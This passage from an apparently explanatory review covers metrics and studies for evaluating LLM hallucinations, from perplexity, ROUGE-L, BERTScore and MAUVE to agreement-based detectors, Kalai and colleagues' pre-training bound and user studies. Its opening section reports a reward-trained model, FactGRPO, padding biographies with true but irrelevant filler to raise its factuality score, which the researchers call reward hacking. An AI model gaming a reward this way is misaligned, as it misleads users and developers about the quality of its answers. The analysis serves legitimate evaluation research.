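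A filler claim is one that is true but irrelevant. In one test, a version of FactGRPO was asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. The response scored 0.93 on the S/(1 + T) term. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model switched to the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

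This version was trained without the relevance term, but a second version trained with it did no better overall. The judge preferred the second version's responses in about a third of cases, so the term added only 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

Filler claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and responses with more of them tended to earn higher rewards. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the developers wanted. But their figures do not show that the reward caused the filler. Among the methods that answered at length, each with 490 biographies, the share containing filler ranged from 36% to 46%, so FactGRPO's share was no higher than the others'. The 15-point drop on the other requests is more suggestive, because it was the largest of any version.

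### How reliable the filter is

The relevance filter in this study also made mistakes. Among the hand-labelled claims on which two of the researchers agreed, it was right about 99% of those it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The drops of 4 to 15 points are therefore an upper bound.

Both filters removed many relevant claims, which supports the objection from Song and colleagues. But the answer about garden designers is the kind of behaviour that SAFE's developers had in mind and that Song and colleagues had not seen. A relevance filter keeps padding from earning credit but also lowers the scores of some good answers. Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting a score that accounts for relevance, along with the number of claims and the share of questions the model declines to answer.

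Some errors depend on how strict the rules are. The researchers counted a claim as irrelevant if it was mainly about a related person or place, added detail that the user had not requested, or was about the answer itself. Even a useful warning that the answer may be out of date therefore counts as irrelevant. When unsure, they chose "irrelevant". Even with written rules, the two researchers agreed on only 84% of the claims.

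### Grading claims instead of removing them

Some padding stays on topic, so a relevance filter might keep it. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets perfect precision. It proposes counting only claims that are informative and unique. Amatya and colleagues found a milder case, in which VeriScore gave credit twice for the claim that a woman was a community leader because one copy had "an" instead of "a".

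Relevance also comes in degrees, but a filter can only keep or remove each claim. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to label each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question, whether or not it is true. It then calculates precision for the vital claims alone. If a user asks how many planets the solar system has, the number is vital and the order of the planets is not. An answer that gives the number as nine but is otherwise accurate can have high ordinary precision, even though it gets the vital claim wrong.

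Wanner and colleagues took answers to 6,733 questions and had a language model change the most important piece of information in each. This lowered ordinary precision by only about 5–7%. In the unaltered answers to questions with a single correct answer, about 10 of the 22 claims in an average response were "less important". Precision for vital claims excludes these, so padding cannot raise it. A correction of a false premise could count as vital, because it settles the question even if it is worded quite differently.

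Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, apply grading to recall. A language model extracts facts from retrieved documents, and a judge model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question (r) and its salience, meaning how central it is to the subject (s). The importance of a fact is

importance = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4,

where α and β are weights. Recall is the total importance of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the list has three facts, with ratings of 5, 4 and 2 on both scales. Their importance is 1, 0.75 and 0.25. An answer that covers the first two has a recall of 1.75/2 = 0.875, compared with 0.67 if all three counted equally.

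VeriScore's recall rises with any supported claim until it reaches its maximum, but in this version recall rises only when the answer covers a fact on the list. Adding facts about immigration law to an answer about Leon Wildes would raise recall little or not at all. However, a useful caveat that does not appear in the retrieved documents doesn't raise recall either, because it isn't on the list.

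## Measuring similarity to good samples

A weather forecast in rhyming couplets can be accurate and on topic but still look wrong, because forecasts do not normally rhyme. Plausibility measures how closely the form of an output matches that of good samples. Chakraborty and colleagues leave the developer to choose the samples and the critic function that scores the similarity. The meaning of the score depends on the samples, which could be one reference answer, several thousand news articles or a language model's entire training data.

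### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens, w₁ to w_T, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)), summed from t = 1 to T.

The good samples are the scoring model's training texts. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 10 means it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

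Suppose each word is one token, and a model gives the first six words of "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889" a probability of 0.5 each and the year 0.8. The perplexity is about 1.87. If the sentence ends in 1899 instead, and that year has a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 2.78. The same words in reverse order might have a probability of 0.01 each, which gives a perplexity of 100. Garbling the text therefore raises perplexity much more than changing the date does.

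The false date stands out even less in a longer text. In a 50-token paragraph where every token except the year has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 1.98 with the right year and 2.09 with the wrong one. To avoid this dilution, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, score only the pair of neighbouring words with the lowest average probability. The pair "in 1899" averages 0.275 whether the text has seven words or fifty.

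A lower perplexity is not always better. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), human text had a perplexity of 12.38, and text with a much lower perplexity tended to get stuck in repetition loops. In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) call such repetition the "boredom trap" and the incoherence that comes with high perplexity the "confusion trap". Flagging scores far from the human level in either direction can help catch both, but unusual wording can cause false alarms. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the continuation with the highest perplexity was a well-formed text that used the word "carrot" in an odd context, while one made up of repetitions had one of the lowest.

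Perplexity also does not compare the output with a source. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives the example of a message about the weather that arrives as "A dog is sleeping on the sofa". The sentence is fluent, so its perplexity can be low, even though it conveys none of the original message.

### Similarity to a reference answer

ROUGE-L narrows the good samples to one reference text, or a few. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the output and the reference, ignoring any words in between. Dividing the length of this series by the number of words in the output gives precision, and dividing it by the number in the reference gives recall. The score is their harmonic mean, from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical texts. These are the scores against the reference "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889":

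| Output | Shared series | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899 (false) | the Eiffel Tower was completed in | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 |
| It opened to the public in 1889 (true) | the … in 1889 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |
| 1889 in completed was Tower Eiffel The (garbled) | any one word | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 |

ROUGE-L detects the garbled sentence, but it scores the false one twice as high as the true one. It counts every word equally, so one wrong year lowers the score no more than one wrong preposition. Valjakka and colleagues report that researchers have used cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5 to turn ROUGE-L scores into correctness labels. A cut-off of 0.5 would accept the false sentence and reject the true one, and a cut-off of 0.3 would accept both.

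Word overlap also misses paraphrases. With "people like foreign cars" as the reference, "people like visiting places abroad" has a ROUGE-L of 0.44 and "consumers prefer imported cars" only 0.25. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, use these sentences to show the same fault in two other overlap measures. BERTScore compares vectors instead of words. A language model called BERT, or a similar one, turns each token into a vector that reflects its context. The program then matches each token xᵢ of the reference with the most similar token yⱼ of the output, and averages the similarities:

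recall = (1/|x|) Σ maxⱼ sim(xᵢ, yⱼ), summed over the |x| tokens of the reference.

Precision does the same starting from the output, and the final score is again the harmonic mean of the two. Raw scores are hard to interpret because they fall in a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate the average score b for a million pairs of random sentences and rescale each score to (score − b)/(1 − b). A rescaled score of 0 means the two texts are about as similar as a random pair, and 1 means a perfect match.

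BERTScore should narrow the gap between the two Eiffel Tower sentences by giving "opened" some credit for resembling "completed", but it is unlikely to penalise the false year much. If the six shared words have a similarity of 1 and the two years have a similarity of 0.9, the raw score is 6.9/7 ≈ 0.99. BERTScore can give rare words more weight, which would help the year count more, but no weighting could bring this score below 0.9.

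### Comparing whole collections

A chatbot that sent the same well-written reply to every message could do well on perplexity, although its replies as a whole would look nothing like human conversation. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) compares a collection of machine texts with a collection of human texts, which serve as the good samples. A language model turns each text into a vector, and a clustering program sorts the vectors into groups. P is the share of the human texts that falls in each group, and Q is the share of the machine texts that does.

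The next step is to mix the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and measure how far each collection is from the mixture with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P|R) = Σ P(j) log(P(j)/R(j)), summed over the groups j.

KL(P|R) is zero if P and R are identical. Each value of λ between 0 and 1 gives a point with coordinates exp(−c KL(Q|R)) and exp(−c KL(P|R)), where c is a scaling constant. These points form a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. The area is 1 if P and Q are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge.

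Suppose human news articles are half reports and half interviews, while a model writes 90% reports and 10% interviews. With λ = 0.5, the mixture has 70% reports and 30% interviews. The divergences are 0.116 for the machine text and 0.087 for the human text, so if c is 1, the point is (0.89, 0.92). The first coordinate falls when a model often writes things that people rarely write, such as endless repetition, and the second falls when it rarely writes things that people often write.

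In tests on web text and news, Pillutla and colleagues found that larger models generally scored closer to human text on MAUVE. But MAUVE scores a whole collection of outputs, not each one. Changing every date in a set of news articles would probably barely affect the score, because MAUVE would still sort most of the articles into the same groups.

### Trained critics and distance from the familiar

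A trained critic is a classifier that learns to separate good samples from others. Its score is the estimated probability that a text belongs to the good set. If the training data contain equal numbers of both, an ideal critic would give a text x the score

D(x) = g(x)/(g(x) + o(x)),

where g(x) and o(x) are the probabilities of x among the good samples and the others. A text that is three times as likely among the good samples scores 0.75.

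What a critic learns depends on the samples it is trained to distinguish from the good ones. If they are shuffled sentences, it can succeed by checking word order, without detecting false dates. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes a way to make the task harder. A program takes a true statement, replaces one detail with alternatives from the rest of the dataset, and favours the false versions with low perplexity. The program would probably replace 1889 with 1899 more often than with 1432. Zhang and colleagues add that critics trained to recognise human writing may work poorly on new kinds of text.

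Sometimes a critic can't learn to spot wrong answers from their form. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports on a classifier for separating right from wrong answers by an Apple on-device model. All the answers sounded confident, and the classifier used only features that a user could see. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranked a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, was 55%, which is not meaningfully better than the 50% expected from guessing.

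A developer who has good samples but nothing to contrast them with can measure distance instead. One common method turns the samples into vectors and computes their mean μ and their covariance Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance of a new output with vector z is

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

A deviation from the mean counts for more in directions where good samples vary little. Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An output at (2, 0) has a distance of 2, while one at (0, 0.5) has a distance of 5. The developer could flag any output that is farther from the mean than 99% of a fresh batch of good samples.

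Applied to a hospital's discharge letters, this check could flag one that is full of slang, is in the wrong language or turns into computer code. But it could also flag a correct letter about a very rare disease, and it would probably pass a standard letter with the wrong dose. The probability a model gives an output is not a safe substitute for the output's distance from good samples. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which image generators gave higher probabilities to some images from outside their training distribution than to images from within it.

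Current chatbots rarely produce text that fails such checks. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) argues that because models are fluent by default, surface plausibility "draws no useful boundary" between hallucinations and other outputs. The paper instead defines plausibility as confidence, and counts a response as confident unless it openly expresses uncertainty.

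### Whether token probabilities carry information about truth

Researchers also compute perplexity from the probabilities a model gave to its own answer. The good samples are then the answers this model is likely to give. Perplexity can help detect errors in this case if the model spreads its probability over many answers when it does not know the right one.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, with GPT-4o-mini labelling the answers. These are the AUROC scores of two methods on the answers of two models. "Similarity" is a BERTScore comparison between an answer and five other answers that the model gave to the same question:

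| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B, similarity | Qwen3 14B, perplexity | Qwen3 14B, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 76% | 73% | 67% | 60% |
| Summarisation | 64% | 62% | 54% | 54% |
| Scientific reasoning | 64% | 74% | 55% | 65% |
| Use of software tools | 83% | 79% | 80% | 70% |

Both methods give some information about truth, but for Qwen's summaries they did little better than guessing. For two of the four models that Qiao and colleagues tested, perplexity had an AUROC of 82–83% on trivia questions but only 30–39% on questions about a supplied passage. A score below 50% means that wrong answers tended to have lower perplexity than right ones. Scoring the least confident pair of words raised the results on the passage questions to 67–84%, so the token probabilities did contain useful information that was lost in averaging.

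For short factual answers, the first token's probabilities contain much of the information gained by comparing sampled answers. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) measured how concentrated these probabilities were on a few candidates. Across three small models, this measure had an average AUROC of 82.0%, compared with 79.3% for agreement among ten sampled answers, and took about one-eleventh of the computation. The advantage was statistically significant in only three of six comparisons. They do not expect the method to catch false answers to which the model gives a high probability.

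The link between perplexity and accuracy is weaker in longer text. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found no correlation between perplexity and FActScore in texts on scientific topics. Models fine-tuned with differential privacy, which limits what they can learn from any one training example, often wrote text with lower perplexity than an ordinary model's, but the text was less accurate.

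Veličković and colleagues prove that part of the problem is unavoidable for a common class of language models. They consider a model that copies strings of zeros and ones. If the model can copy some infinitely long string correctly and with high confidence, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly with hardly any effect on perplexity.

Suppose the model has to copy 999 zeros followed by a one, but gives zero a probability of 0.999 at every step. It wrongly writes 1,000 zeros. This copy has a perplexity of 1.001, while the correct copy has 1.008. Averaging over all the steps hides the one error, and the wrong copy even gets the better (lower) score.

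### When agreement among answers is informative

Comparing sampled answers can miss a mistake that the model repeats. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, crosses this weakness with the weakness of token probabilities to predict which method can catch which error:

| | Wrong answer varies between samples | Same wrong answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Agreement can catch it | Neither can catch it |
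| Low token probability | Both can catch it | Token probability can catch it |

An independent judge model may still catch an error that escapes both methods, provided that it does not share the misconception.

On trivia questions, the best agreement method had an AUROC of 81% for Llama 3 8B but 65% for GPT-4o, and the best token-probability method fell from 79% to 68%. Chauhan thinks this is because more of the larger model's errors are confident and repeated. Model size doesn't fully explain the drop, because the same two kinds of method reached 77% and 80% for GPT-4o on questions about people and things of varying fame. On questions that have no answer, both were close to guessing for GPT-4o, since the model often made up the same confident answer each time.

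Repeated errors are common on some tasks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) sampled eight more answers to each financial question and called an answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Qwen3 8B was the most accurate of three models, but 82% of its answers were confident and almost a quarter of those were wrong, which amounts to 19% of all its answers. Llama 3.1 8B, the least accurate model, gave confident answers much less often, and 5% of all its answers were both confident and wrong.

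In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in 28% of cases on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, no matter which researcher ran the test. Some of the agreement came from an option's position in the list rather than its content, and a few of the official answers may be wrong.

The kind of question matters too. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that most errors on TruthfulQA, which invites popular misconceptions, recurred however the researchers worded the prompt. Errors on Med-HALT, a medical test, looked more like guesses, so agreement should be more useful on questions like Med-HALT's.

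How well agreement between samples predicts correctness also depends on how developers trained the model. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question from models of many sizes. When models that had only been through pre-training answered directly, and 70% of samples gave the same answer, that answer was right about 70% of the time, with a similar match at other levels of agreement. They suggest that pre-training encourages this match because a model that was 70% confident but only 60% accurate could predict its training text better by lowering its confidence.

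Later training on preferences or rewards removes that pressure, and many of the resulting models were overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning could instead make models underconfident. When pre-trained models reasoned before answering school maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even when far fewer than 100% of the samples agreed on it. A developer who uses agreement to flag errors therefore needs to set a separate threshold for each model and way of answering.

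Even with a well-chosen threshold, a detector may be better at catching the less dangerous errors. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 hallucination detection methods and found that they flagged responses that openly expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. Confident errors are more dangerous because users have less reason to check them than an answer that begins "I am not sure".

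## Why fluent text can be unacceptable

An answer can be well formed without being believable, and believable without being fit for use. Suppose a user asks when the last train to Leeds leaves, and the timetable shows 22:15:

| Answer | Well formed | Believable | Fit for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last train leaves at 22:15. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The last train leaves at 23:40. | Yes | Yes | No |
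| The last train leaves at 31:40. | Yes | No | No |
| Last train leave 22:15. | No | Yes | Yes |

The user can dismiss 31:40, because no clock shows that time. The answer most likely to leave someone stranded is 23:40.

### Judging whether a sentence is well formed

Linguists ask native speakers how natural a sentence sounds and call the result an acceptability judgement. This judgement does not cover whether the sentence is true or useful. For example, English speakers recognise Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence from 1957, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", as grammatical, but not "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless".

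Grammaticality differs slightly from linguistic acceptability. As Lappin (2026) explains in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, grammaticality belongs to a linguist's theory of the language, so nobody can observe it directly. Acceptability is observable, comes in degrees, and depends on context. When people read a sentence after a passage of text, even an unrelated one, they rate bad sentences higher and good ones lower than they would in isolation. One proposed reason is that reading the passage leaves them with less attention for the sentence.

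Researchers have turned such judgements into tests for language models. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced CoLA, a collection of 10,657 English sentences that linguists had published as examples of grammatical or ungrammatical usage. A model has to label each sentence as one or the other, and the neural networks of the time did far worse than people.

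*BLiMP* (2019) uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs covering 12 areas. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores". The model passes if it gives the good sentence a higher probability than the bad one, so it does not need a definition of "grammatical".

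### Correcting probability for length and word frequency

Raw probability is a poor measure of how natural a single sentence sounds. Every extra word lowers it, so long sentences score worse than short ones. Rare words lower it too. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) points out that a sentence about Tuvalu will probably score lower than the same sentence about France, although both are equally fluent.

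The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, corrects for both. For a sentence S with |S| words, it is

SLOR(S) = (log p_m(S) − log p_u(S))/|S|,

where p_m(S) is the probability that the language model gives the sentence. The unigram probability, p_u(S), is what you get by multiplying together how common each word is on its own, ignoring the order. Subtracting its logarithm removes the penalty for rare words, and dividing by |S| removes the penalty for length.

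Here is an example with invented probabilities and logarithms to base 10:

| Sentence | log p_m | log p_u | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| She flew to France | −8 | −12 | 1 |
| She flew to Tuvalu | −11 | −15 | 1 |
| She flew France to | −10 | −12 | 0.5 |

The garbled sentence about France has a higher raw probability than the good sentence about Tuvalu. With SLOR, the two good sentences score the same and the garbled one scores lower. A score of 1 means that, on average, the context makes each word ten times as likely as it would be on its own, and a score of 0.5 means about three times as likely.

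In experiments from 2017 that Lappin reviews, people rated sentences that researchers had made slightly odd by machine-translating them into another language and back. The best model's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.53, and the researchers needed a correction such as SLOR to get a reasonable match. But for two later models, BERT and XLNet, a score that corrected only for length worked best, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.74. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) also found that SLOR did not perform well with the models it tested.

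### What probability reveals about grammar

Even a corrected score mixes grammar with meaning. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, express this by treating each sentence s as an attempt to convey a message m:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m), summed over all messages m and both values of g.

Here g is 1 if the writer follows the rules of grammar and 0 otherwise. A sentence can therefore be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because few people would want to say what it means. People seldom write about several moons, and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge".

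Comparing two sentences with nearly the same message largely cancels out the effect of meaning on their probabilities. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3 70B on such pairs in English, and the models assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time. The researchers then mixed all the sentences together and tried to separate the grammatical from the ungrammatical using five scores, including raw probability and SLOR. For every score, the chance that a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one (the AUROC) was at most 75%.

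Some linguists take this poor separation as evidence against the models, because people can judge a sentence without seeing it paired with another. Hu and colleagues reply that even a model with a good grasp of grammar would show the same poor separation, since its probabilities also have to reflect what people talk about. The reply is convincing, but it does not show that the models have mastered grammar, and they still chose the wrong sentence in about a fifth of the pairs.

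A more probable text can also be less coherent. In another study that Lappin reviews, researchers compared 60 human stories about sequences of film images with stories by five models. When they measured predictability with Qwen3-VL, one of the five, the other models' stories were much more predictable than the human stories, with perplexities of 3.1 to 4.3 compared with 13.6. But the human stories scored higher on a combined measure of coherence, at 0.50 compared with 0.32 to 0.45.

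### Why pre-training produces fluency before truth

Pre-training rewards a model for matching the distribution of its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained this way will make errors wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart. Their proof recasts writing as answering the question "Is this valid?"

They start with a set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that it gives to the texts in E. They then set the model a classification test. Half of the test items come from the training data, which they assume to be entirely valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. The model counts as answering "valid" if it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of test items that it misclassifies, then

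err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing how much each mistake contributes to the two error rates. An error that the model wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.

The model can also wrongly reject a valid text by giving it a probability below the threshold. The next step of the proof is to consider all the texts below the threshold together. If the model gives this group about the same total probability as the training data do, most of that probability goes to errors, because each valid text in the group can receive only a little of it.

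The last two terms allow for exceptions. The first, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, δ, is the difference between the total probability of texts above the threshold under the model and under the training data. It is a weak measure of calibration, and pre-training tends to keep it small.

For example, suppose a model knows nothing about when a person was born and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and the model rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 ≈ 99.7%, almost exactly the model's real error rate of 364/365.

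A model can escape the bound by declining to answer. Suppose half of the training replies about this person give the birthday and half are "I don't know". A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. But it gives that reply a probability of 1, compared with 0.5 in the training data, so δ is 0.5 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues note in their earlier paper that such a model avoids errors only by failing at the basic goal of pre-training, which is to model the language in its data.

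### Rules that recur and facts that appear once

The theorem applies to every kind of error, including bad grammar. Grammar follows recurring patterns, so a model can learn to recognize ungrammatical sentences, but birthdays have no such patterns that would let it recognize a wrong date.

A model can learn grammar easily only if it can represent it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Suppose such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model cannot use "She" or "He" to choose. If the two sentences are equally common, it must make errors at least half the time. Current models can use the whole sentence.

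For facts without a pattern, the error rate after pre-training should be at least roughly the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples that state a fact appearing nowhere else in the data. The earlier example, in which 20% of birthdays appeared once, uses this rule.

The number of singletons, facts the model has seen only once, helps predict how often it will be wrong because it can be used to estimate how many facts the model has never seen. The method goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a reader goes through 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who come up only once. Turing's method estimates that about 20% of further mentions would concern somebody new. A model asked about those people can only guess or decline to answer.

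The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. With a billion examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound is about 19%. With a million examples, it is only about 8%, so the simple version of the rule needs a lot of data. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient method can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate while staying calibrated, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

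### Assumptions and objections

The theorem assumes that all the training data are valid and that its questions have the same distribution as users' questions. Kalai and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, but expect real data to produce more errors. The result for one-off facts also assumes that each correct answer is random, unrelated to the others, and can be written in only one way. But many real facts are partly predictable. For example, a model can often guess a person's native language from their nationality, even if its training data never state the language.

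Calibration is a more serious restriction. The bound describes a model straight after pre-training, but people mostly use models that developers have trained further. Kalai and colleagues say that a model that no longer hallucinates should be poorly calibrated in their sense, so the theorem does not show that finished products must hallucinate. They argue separately that hallucinations persist because of how developers score models. A model can also look up a birthday on the web instead of relying on what it learned in pre-training.

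Kalai and colleagues also point out a case that seems not to fit. Scholars and publishers advertise books and articles widely, so most references should appear more than once in the training data and the singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. The theorem gives only a minimum hallucination rate, so this doesn't contradict it. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be poor, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. That is plausible, but it means the singleton rate alone cannot predict how often a model will invent a reference. They also report that later experiments by other researchers largely support the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

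The argument applies to any model that fits a distribution of text, not only to systems that predict one word at a time. Other theorists reach a related conclusion with a different argument. They show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

### Whether readers notice the errors

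If a model writes its guesses as fluently as its facts, readers have to spot the errors from the content alone. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general questions: a true one, one with a subtle fabrication and one with an obvious fabrication. In one case, the true answer described something as white. The subtle fabrication called it a "pale violet hue", and the obvious one called it neon green and mentioned a secret closely guarded by space agencies.

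Each of the 419 participants saw 18 answers, six of each type, and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. About half of the participants also saw a warning that responses might contain inaccurate information. The researchers counted a rating of 4 or 5 as correct for a true answer, and 1 or 2 as correct for a false one:

| Answer | Average rating | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.99 | 72.3% |
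| Subtle fabrication | 3.21 | 28.6% |
| Obvious fabrication | 2.43 | 52.9% |

Participants were correct on 29% of the subtle fabrications, which is worse than the 40% expected from clicking at random. A rating of 3 meant "unsure" but counted as a failure, so the other 71% of ratings did not necessarily come from people who were fooled. The average ratings show that people could tell the three types apart to some extent.

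The warning raised detection a little, from 25.3% to 31.8% for subtle fabrications and from 48.4% to 57.4% for obvious ones, without lowering trust in the true answers. But it did not significantly change how often people clicked "like". Participants liked 52% of the subtle fabrications, so a developer who uses likes as training data could reinforce them.

The errors in the study may differ from those in ordinary use because the researchers asked the model to make things up. The study also had no clumsy answers for comparison, so it shows that readers miss errors in fluent text but not how much the fluency contributes.

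### Longer and more confident answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the wording directly. They showed 301 people a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, with its explanation of each. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct without seeing the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

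With the models' usual explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. These are the AUROC scores, where 50% is guessing:

| Model and questions | Readers' estimates | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 58.9% | 75.1% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 60.2% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 59.2% | 78.1% |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations did not pass much of it on to readers.

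In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They also varied the length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Its briefest replies gave only the answer and the level of certainty, in about nine words.

Readers trusted the answer more when the wording was more confident or when the explanation was longer. Longer explanations did not help them judge the answer. Their AUROC was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the briefest replies, a difference too small to count as evidence of an effect. These results fit the finding by Hosking and colleagues that crowdworkers overlooked errors in assertive text.

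Confident wording is useful when it matches the facts. When the researchers selected only the cases in which the wording matched the model's own confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low-confidence answer, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they did not choose the right answer more often on the multiple-choice questions, because they could see that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to pick the right one.

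The participants' lack of knowledge also limits what the study shows. Most were not experts in the subjects, and the researchers told those answering trivia questions not to look anything up. The questions were also unusually hard for the models, which got only about 50% to 63% right. A specialist reading about their own field might do much better.

### Measuring how reliable an answer seems

Users' impressions are worth measuring separately from accuracy. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) offer a ten-item questionnaire for this in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. It covers factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation and response to correction, with one favourable and one unfavourable statement about each. Users rate how much they agree with each statement. The two on presentation are that false information was easy to recognise and that the model presented it in a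 confident and misleading way.

Each reply scores from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). If p is the reply to the favourable statement and n the reply to the unfavourable one, the score for that topic is

s = (p − n)/4,

and the overall score is the average of the five. A second figure, c = (p + n)/4, shows whether the replies are consistent. Suppose a user agrees that false information was easy to recognise (1) but strongly agrees that the model presented it misleadingly (2). The score is −0.25, and c is 0.75, which is far enough from zero to suggest mixed feelings or a misunderstanding.

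In a trial, 193 people each tried two of five chatbots and completed the questionnaire after each. They asked questions whose answers they knew or could check, as well as trick questions about things such as a chemist who does not exist. These were the average scores:

| Topic | Score |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.34 |
| Logic | 0.31 |
| Response to correction | 0.29 |
| Sources | 0.18 |
| Presentation | 0.09 |

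Users agreed in 43.8% of evaluations that the chatbot had presented false information confidently and misleadingly, but in only 22.8% that it had frequently produced false information. Their main complaint was that they could not easily tell when it was wrong.

The scale measures only what users noticed. Nobody checked the chatbots' answers independently, and a chatbot whose errors users missed would get a high score. The trick questions also make these scores a poor guide to everyday use. Müller and colleagues propose comparing the scale with expert fact-checking, and say they should rename or redesign it if the correlation is below 0.20.

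### Correct answers in clumsy language

Bad grammar can also make a reader reject a correct answer. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) gives rules for labelling the answers of 17 models to 827 questions in Arabic. Annotators label an answer "no hallucination" if it contains the correct information, even if it is not fluent. For example, "Last train leave 22:15" would get this label if the last train does leave at 22:15.

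Under these rules, a wrong answer stated as fact is a hallucination, while the same answer expressed with doubt is only an error. Fluency does not affect the label, even though Alansari and Luqman describe hallucinations in their introduction as fluent and convincing. If the time is wrong, an annotator would label "Last train leave 23:40" a hallucination despite its grammar.

The rules work for testing factual accuracy, but they are not enough to decide whether an answer is fit for use. A traveller can act on "Last train leave 22:15", but a railway company would have to rewrite it before putting it on its website.

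## How outputs are labelled, and how far the labels agree

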